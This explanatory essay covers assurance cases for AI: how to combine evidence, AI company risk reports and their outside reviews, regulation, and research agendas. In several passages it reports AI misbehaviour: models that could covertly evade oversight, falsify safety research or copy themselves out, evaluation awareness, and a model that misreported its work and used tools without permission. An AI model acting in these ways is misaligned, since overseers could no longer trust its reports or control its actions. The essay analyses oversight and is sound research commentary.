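| The software flags most bleeds here | It flagged 89 of the 100 bleeds among 800 of the hospital's own scans | The hospital has since bought a new scanner |
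| Radiologists still read missed bleeds in time | In a four-week trial, they read 99% of unflagged scans within two hours | Waits may be longer at night |
| Patients with flagged scans benefit | The median wait for a flagged scan fell from 50 minutes to 20 | Staff may have hurried because they knew about the trial |
| A damaged file cannot stop the reading list | A checked proof that the image decoder never crashes | The hospital may use a different processor |
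| Staff will notice if the software gets worse | Every month, a radiologist rechecks 100 unflagged scans | So few scans may contain hardly any bleeds |

The claim about missed bleeds is there because the software can do harm when it moves some scans up the list and pushes others down. With a sensitivity of 88.8%, a specificity of 92.1% and bleeds in 5% of scans, the software flags about 12 scans in 100. In a queue of 20, a scan with a missed bleed at the front would drop behind two or three flagged scans and wait 20 to 30 minutes longer if each takes ten minutes to read.

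The hospital can answer the doubt about the scanner by testing the software on new scans, or it can narrow the top claim to the old scanner. If it does neither, whoever signs the case has to accept the doubt knowingly.

A monthly check of 100 unflagged scans could easily fail to show a fall in sensitivity from 89% to 70%, because the expected number of missed bleeds would rise only from 0.6 to 1.7. But radiologists read every scan anyway, so the hospital can count how many of the bleeds they find had no flag. In a month with 1,000 scans and 50 bleeds, that number would rise from five or six to 15.

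This case does not include the brightness guarantee. The guarantee is the most rigorous evidence a manufacturer could offer about the network, but none of the smaller claims depends on it.

### Why nobody can multiply the branches

It is tempting to give each smaller claim a probability and multiply. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of the five, this gives 0.95^5, or 77%. The calculation is right only if the claims fail independently of one another. Without that assumption, the probability that all of them hold has only these limits:

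1 − (sum of the chances that each fails) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the lowest single probability

Here, the probability that all the claims are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. For ten claims at 90% each, it could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 35%, but that assumes the claims are independent.

The product also depends on how the author divides the case into claims. If the hospital splits the claim about flagging bleeds into separate claims for five types of bleed, again at 95% each, the product drops from 77% to 63%, although the software and the hospital have not changed.

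Several pieces of evidence for the same claim can make it look better supported than it is. If two checks each have a 10% chance of missing a serious fault, the chance that both miss it is 1% if they are independent. If both rely on the same radiologist's readings, the chance may be as high as 10%. Averaging confidence across claims can also mislead. Four claims at 99% and one at 20% average about 83%, but if the top claim needs all five, confidence in it should be no higher than 20%.

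The percentages measure different things. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that works 95% of the time, a proof gives certainty about a model of a processor, and "95% sure" from a radiologist is an opinion. Claims that nobody thought to include have no percentage. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that the methods can give implausible results. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed an approach called Assurance 2.0, prefer that reviewers ask whether any remaining doubt could change the decision. Numbers are still useful for a single claim, such as a miss rate, where their meaning is clear.

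### Anthropic's risk report

AI companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind about their most capable models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses misalignment at length, meaning cases where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned model with wide access inside an organisation could, for example, falsify safety research or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic rated this risk as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, notes that the company's previous rating was "very low".

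The argument rests on eight claims. Some are about how likely various kinds of misalignment are and how much harm they would do, and others are about whether Anthropic would stop the harm in time. The most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the rest of the argument is of the form "we looked for this problem and did not find it", which is weak evidence if a model can hide the problem.

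Because so many branches share this assumption, multiplying them can badly understate the risk. Take some invented numbers. There is a 10% chance that a model can hide its misbehaviour. If it can't, the chance of a dangerous flaw that nobody has noticed is 2%, and the chance that safeguards fail to contain it is 5%. If it can, those chances are 30% and 80%. Averaged over both possibilities, they are 4.8% and 12.5%, and their product is 0.6%. The correct calculation keeps the two possibilities apart:

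0.9 × 2% × 5% + 0.1 × 30% × 80% ≈ 2.5%

That is four times as high.

Anthropic lists several doubts of its own. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, evaluation awareness might be more common than it appears, and some misalignment that arises only in particular contexts might be harder to find. Events had already weakened parts of the case. A hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made Anthropic less sure that severe misalignment would not arise by accident. At publication, the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AISI exercise in which Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations.

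A case can also fail because a safeguard was not running. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests. Testing how well the classifiers work would not have revealed the gap, just as testing the hospital's network would not reveal that somebody had installed the wrong version.

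### What the reviewers accepted

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

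So the reviewers accepted the top claim but not most of the argument for it, which affects how long the conclusion will hold. Good evidence of alignment might carry over, at least partly, to the next model trained in the same way, but an argument from limited capability gets weaker with each more capable model. The review covered models as of 15 July 2026, and by November Anthropic had announced Mythos 5.2.

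Earlier reviews were much the same. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic's pilot report that the risk was low, citing limited capabilities and experience with earlier models. In March, METR (2026) questioned how strong the reasoning was in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and whether the report's alignment assessment was sensitive enough to find problems.

A review from May is the clearest example of a reviewer accepting a conclusion but not the argument for it. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because its sample was too small and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. More seriously, the argument considered only full automation,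 although AI could speed up research dangerously long before that. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Outside review therefore corrected the reasons for the ratings but not the ratings themselves, with one partial exception. METR had much fuller access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based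 this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. The timing doesn't show that the review prompted the statement.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests led OpenAI to drop its planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI made this decision although the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

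Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It did worse than its predecessor in both areas, as Kanchwala (2026) also reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

Comparing the new model with its predecessor made the evidence much easier to act on. It was enough to show that the new model did worse than one already in use, on behaviour OpenAI had decided to measure, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe or ruling out hidden misalignment. METR, in contrast, had to judge whether an absolute level of risk was low, and it reviewed models that were already running.

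The tests also took place early enough that someone could still block the model. OpenAI had already described an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that can block a model even from internal use. After an incident involving Hugging Face earlier in the year, OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

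The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence about the models that pass. OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and set the passing standard, which it could lower when a competitor is ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, may have passed because it is more honest or because it is better at recognising tests. An outside reviewer with access to the results before release could help to distinguish between these explanations.

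### What the EU AI Act requires

A company chooses its own claims in a risk report, but the law can fix part of the claim in advance. The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider, usually the manufacturer, intends for it, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documents and advertisements all count. If a manufacturer tests software for reordering a reading list but advertises it as a way to catch bleeds that doctors miss, the manufacturer has to meet the Act's requirements for the advertised use too.

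The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring or credit decisions, and AI in products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, such as most diagnostic software. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Robustness here means coping with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and the cybersecurity duty covers inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 9 also requires providers to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand to suit its intended purpose.

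The Act gives no figure for "appropriate" and doesn't require mathematical proof. A manufacturer could use the brightness guarantee as evidence of resistance to tampering, but could also use tests. A correctly stated accuracy can still mislead a hospital where bleeds are much rarer than in the test. For diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the file. Providers of hiring software and most other stand-alone systems do their own checks.

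The Act came into force in August 2024. It originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The delay was mainly due to the late arrival of the harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general duties into specific technical requirements. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. Their first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was about quality management, or how a company organises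 its work, and not about how accurate its product is. They then adopted a faster procedure to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Without a listed standard for accuracy or robustness, a manufacturer has to argue for its own reading of "appropriate", which in practice means writing something close to an assurance case.

### Aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators set much stricter targets. For large aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects a failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through operation alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Engineers therefore rely on a disciplined process for ordinary software, in which they trace each piece of code to a requirement. This doesn't work for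 a trained network because its parameters don't correspond to particular requirements.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning replaces this with what the agency calls learning assurance. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. An applicant must define the operating conditions, show that the data cover them, and provide evidence that training was stable and the finished model is robust. The applicant must also explain the system's outputs to the people who use it and give a numerical bound on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on test data.

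This last requirement comes closest to asking for a proof. A standard bound for n independent test cases is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 cases and δ at one in a thousand, the added term is 1.9 percentage points. It is a theorem, but it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution, and 1.9% is nowhere near one in a billion. For a critical function, an engineer has to surround the network with a monitor or backup that meets the target by conventional means. EASA also accepts formal methods as one possible form of evidence, and studied them with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on a network that estimates how long a machine part will last. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal rules to follow the guidance.

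Two documents for road vehicles explicitly call for an assurance case. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, covers AI in cars. A developer derives safety requirements for the AI from the hazards of the whole vehicle, analyses how gaps in the training data could lead the system to violate them, tests the result and monitors it after release. The assurance argument has to connect these steps. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, applies to the complete autonomous vehicle, including its maintenance and its behaviour around pedestrians. It consists largely of topics and known pitfalls that the safety case must address, and it requires an independent assessment. It also calls for developers to track indicators during use that would show when an assumption in the case has failed. For a driverless taxi, one indicator could be how often the car detects a cyclist later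 than the case assumes.

Neither document sets a maximum crash rate or requires mathematical proof. A developer can therefore use whatever evidence suits a new design, but two companies can both comply even if one's system is much less safe than the other's. The quality of the result depends heavily on the people who write and assess the case.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticized safety cases in a 2011 paper. Her main objection was that a person whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She would rather have engineers try to show how the system could become unsafe.

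The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case the year before, which should have exposed the danger that caused the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. About 40% of the hazards in the safety case were still marked as open when the manufacturer handed the case over.

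Defenders of assurance cases reply that this was a bad case, and that writing the argument down at least allowed Haddon-Cave to show where it went wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. There is still little experimental evidence that this overcomes the bias, and an author may list only the doubts that are easy to answer. A separate reviewer is probably a better remedy. METR found faults in Anthropic's survey that the company had missed or accepted. Anthropic's August report also includes a review by its own model Claude, but that can't count for much when the question is whether such models hide things.

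Reviewers can share the bias. Accepting a weak argument because the models are probably not capable enough resembles assuming that the Nimrod was safe anyway. METR had test results to support its judgement in May, which is an important difference, but the two cases will become more alike if tests stop keeping up with the models.

Setting an alarm threshold in advance, as in monitoring after release, also limits the bias. The hospital could commit to switching the software off if it misses 12 or more bleeds in a month with 50, regardless of what the author of the case wants to believe by then. Software with a sensitivity of 89% would rarely miss that many by chance.

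## Expert surveys and joint research between academia and industry

Reviewers can only judge evidence that exists. Several groups have asked experts which research would produce better evidence, and public funders and companies are now dividing that research among themselves.

### What 53 specialists would fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked specialists to rate each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. The importance rating shows how strongly specialists agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic harm. The tractability rating shows how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying an area's two average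 ratings gives a "promise" score of up to 25.

Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. The next highest scores went to tests of whether models can help people make weapons of mass destruction, tests for deception, and the monitoring of AI agents. The table shows some of the results.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|
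| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 8 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |

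The exact order is hard to trust, mainly because some areas had few raters, as the last column shows. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to 19.1 and its rank to joint fourth. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with too few ratings and describe the results as directional. The high ratings for finding hidden abilities and for evaluation methods are more reliable because many more people rated those areas.

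About one in ten of the 515 researchers invited took part. Roughly half of those who gave their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government. O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people who had written key papers in the 105 areas, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. This kept out uninformed answers, but people were often rating their own field. Different people also rated different areas, so one area may outrank another only because its specialists are more generous.

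All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues overstate the result when they call this optimism a strong signal for funders, since few researchers would call their own field both unimportant and hopeless.

Formal verification of AI systems was one of the survey's 105 areas, but not one of the 15 it lists as most promising. The definition of tractability may have lowered its ranking, because few proofs about large systems could then be completed within two years. The survey closed in March 2025, 19 months before Anthropic published its proofs about open-source libraries. Those proofs concern ordinary software, so they give more reason to reconsider the low tractability of access control than to expect proofs about language models.

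### Security leaders and formal-methods experts

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society and refined the results in a workshop. The participants, more than 20 in all, ranked formal verification ninth in importance. They meant proofs that rule out particular dangerous actions, such as an AI system sending out data without permission. The top priority was a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI, followed by better sharing of incident information and then rules for what agents may do.

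The paper discloses more about its authors' interests than most do. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests to AI developers and helped design the interviews. Participants ranked specifications for top-tier security testing second in cost-effectiveness, and according to the disclosure statement, such specifications could expand Irregular's market. Another author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, and the statement lists formal verification among the recommendations that could benefit that company. RAND, the US research institute where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers look for signs that these interests had influenced the work. Their review is a useful safeguard, but reviewers who read a finished paper can't tell how the interviews would have turned out if the questions had been worded differently.

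In June 2026 RAND published a survey of 23 formal-methods experts on a narrower subject, the software and hardware on which AI runs. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the survey was meant to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure that infrastructure. These experts know better than most people what a proof can cover and how much work it takes, but they also have a professional interest in the answer. Someone who studies how attackers steal AI models might give a different estimate of how many thefts a proof would prevent.

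A sample of 23 is also too small to show which side of a close question most experts take. Even if RAND had chosen the 23 at random and 14 of them had agreed with a statement, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar experts who agree would run from about 41% to 78%.

RAND also has a stake in the approach. Its Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded a project in which the companies Galois and Math, Inc. use AI to verify critical infrastructure software, as Galois' *High Voltage* describes. Two months after the survey, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommended formal methods for data centres that protect AI models from hostile states. Those data centres would also use strict partitions and hardware that passes data in only one direction, so the proofs would be one defence among several.

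### Where the agendas agree

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, approached the question from safety engineering in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The first research gap they list is a lack of tools for specifying what data a machine-learning component needs and for collecting those data. For the head-scan software, such a specification might require a minimum number of epidural bleeds, scans from every type of scanner and patients of all ages. A developer could then check the data against the specification before training, and a hospital could see which of its patients the specification leaves out.

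The report also recommends attention to shared data sets, because data sets such as ImageNet have driven much of the progress in machine learning. A shared test gives universities and companies a common measure of progress without requiring them to share their methods. VNN-COMP already provides such a test for neural network verifiers.

All of these groups except RAND's 23 experts, who had a narrower task, gave better testing a high priority. Nine of the 15 most promising areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues involve evaluation, detection or monitoring. Participants in *AI Security Priorities* ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance, and the National Academies found that safety-critical machine learning needs new testing methods, standards and regulations.

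This agreement is more convincing than any single ranking because it comes from people who do different jobs and have different systems in mind. But they disagree about what the tests should measure. Specialists in language models mostly want to detect dangerous abilities, while safety engineers first want to know whether a component does its job under the conditions its designers described.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

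ARIA started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 to build a system like the one Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed, in which an AI's outputs must pass a verifier. The programme's three parts were meant to build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, train AI systems to use those tools, and apply the results to real problems.

In November 2025, just before applications were due to close, ARIA cancelled the second part, worth £18 million, or nearly a third of the budget. Dalrymple, who was then running the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, and he now expected companies' models to acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help.

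Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, repeats this reason and adds a second, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient to AI. The first reason made the training part unnecessary, but the second changed the programme's purpose and would have done so even if models had improved slowly.

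ARIA originally meant to show that leading AI models could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade the world that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. It no longer relies on that consensus, and it has given up training specialised systems of its own. Ammann still hopes, more modestly, that working examples will change what engineers and regulators believe is possible. ARIA now puts cybersecurity first, though energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials remain possible applications.

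That choice has a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified software, which included the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. Dalrymple's example of a first project is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet that they once sent over private wires. Improvements to software also reach users sooner than improvements to physical systems, which matters for a programme due to end in 2027.

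The £18 million went to the tools. ARIA wants to replace proof software designed for people with a system that many AI agents can use at once. In the planned database, agents submit each new theorem with a proof, and the database stores the theorem only if a checker accepts the proof. Other agents can then build on the result without checking it again, and failed attempts stay on record so that agents don't have to repeat them. Every theorem in the database is true as long as the checker and the underlying axioms are sound.

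A stored theorem may still be about the wrong thing, so Ammann also wants the toolkit to help people examine specifications and assumptions, for example by showing unusual cases that a specification allows.

By late 2026, ARIA's decision to rely on the companies looked right for proofs about software. Claude achieved far more in the project with Theorem than a team with a share of £18 million probably would have. There is much less evidence that general-purpose AI can write accurate models of a grid or a clinical trial, which the original programme also needed. According to the thesis, the benefit from AI depends on how reliable and well aligned the companies' models are.

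ARIA also expects the companies to benefit. Dalrymple suggests that they could train new models on the open toolkit, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. The publicly funded toolkit would then make the companies' models better at proofs, which would in turn make the toolkit more useful.

### What each side has and lacks

Companies have the models, the computing power to train and run them at scale, and records of how people use them. An outside researcher can send prompts to a released model but can't repeat its training with one part changed. Anthropic did this in its experiments with ethical dilemmas. Outsiders also can't count how often real users get a harmful answer unless the company shares its logs.

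Universities supply much of the theory and many of the open tools. Conformal prediction and most of the leading network verifiers came from academic research, and anyone can run those verifiers on a network without its maker's permission. Academics also have less to lose from a bad result about a product, but they are not always independent, since many rely on companies for free access, grants or their next job.

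AI has made it easier for small academic groups to build ambitious tools, such as the verifier Vibecheck. It also gives the companies that sell the AI more influence over academic work, because they can raise prices or withdraw access.

Keystone, a project funded by ARIA's 2026 call on cybersecurity, brings together industry and academia. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes it as a collaboration with Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university, to build verified software for serving language models. The academics use AI to write the proofs. Such software often processes requests from several customers on the same graphics processor, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another or let an attacker shut down the service for everyone.

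The proofs by Anthropic and Zellic don't cover this kind of software. Even if Keystone succeeds, it will protect only the customers of companies that adopt its software. The university can prove that its own program keeps customers' data separate, but only the company can show that its data centre is running that program.

### Who may see inside, and who may publish

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

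OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" in mid-November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

The scope of an assessment matters because some of the most important problems are ones nobody thought to ask about. An assessor whose agreement covered only deception would have had little reason to notice a gap like the one in Anthropic's classifiers. Someone who can move around the company like an employee has a better chance. OpenAI's arrangement has a different advantage, because four organisations with different methods are less likely to all miss the same problem. METR works at both companies, so it can compare them, but a weakness in its methods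 could affect both sets of reports.

Even narrow redactions can remove much of the important evidence. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's word for its conclusion. A partial remedy would be to let a second evaluator read the full version and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

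Delaying a report can do as much damage as redacting it. A report that a new model hides its mistakes is most useful before the model is released. After a two-month delay, customers might already have moved on to the next version.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates how independent these arrangements are. Bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because government bodies such as UK AISI also test models, but the objection does apply to both of the new arrangements. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators,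 which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

### The case for public money

Participants in the meeting behind *Science of Safe AI* argued that safety research needs public money. Many of them already had grants from the US National Science Foundation, so they had an interest in making that argument, but O'Brien and colleagues also support it. They point out that $10 million over two years is a modest sum for a government, and that important areas with low tractability, such as access control and supply-chain security, may need larger and longer investments than other funders usually make.

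Companies now fund and publish much of this research. Anthropic and Theorem produced the largest set of software proofs, and Google DeepMind produced the proofs about Signal. Companies also publish unflattering results, such as Anthropic's report that training Claude on examples of resisting temptation barely worked, which anyone training a model can learn from. Charities also fund research, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million on 21 areas of safety research, several times the sum in the survey's definition of tractability.

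This weakens the general claim that the work will not happen without the state. ARIA reached a similar conclusion about one part of its own programme when it stopped paying for skills that companies were developing anyway. The claim remains strong for research that a company has reasons to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may want to understate what its model can do to meet a regulator's standards, so it may not invest enough in detecting hidden abilities. A company also has little reason to pay for a test that would let customers compare it with its rivals, or to spend years maintaining a free tool that its rivals use.

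Readers of published research can't see what a company decided not to publish. If a company runs 20 experiments and releases only the five most reassuring, each may be accurate and the overall impression still wrong. Public funders can require researchers to register a study in advance and report the result whatever it is. Vaid registered his experiments on cheating agents in advance without being required to.

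Government funding also creates problems. Some survey respondents worried that tools for monitoring AI agents are similar to tools for watching people, and wanted funders to favour monitoring that governments don't directly control. One respondent warned that research on forecasting new abilities could help developers create them, and suggested giving independent researchers access to the most advanced models instead.

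A university with a $10 million grant still can't examine a model before its release unless the developer agrees. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that governments encourage companies to waive fees for researchers and give them access to models before release, possibly by offering tax incentives to companies that submit to independent evaluation. For questions that researchers can answer only with a company's internal records, these measures would probably help more than another grant.
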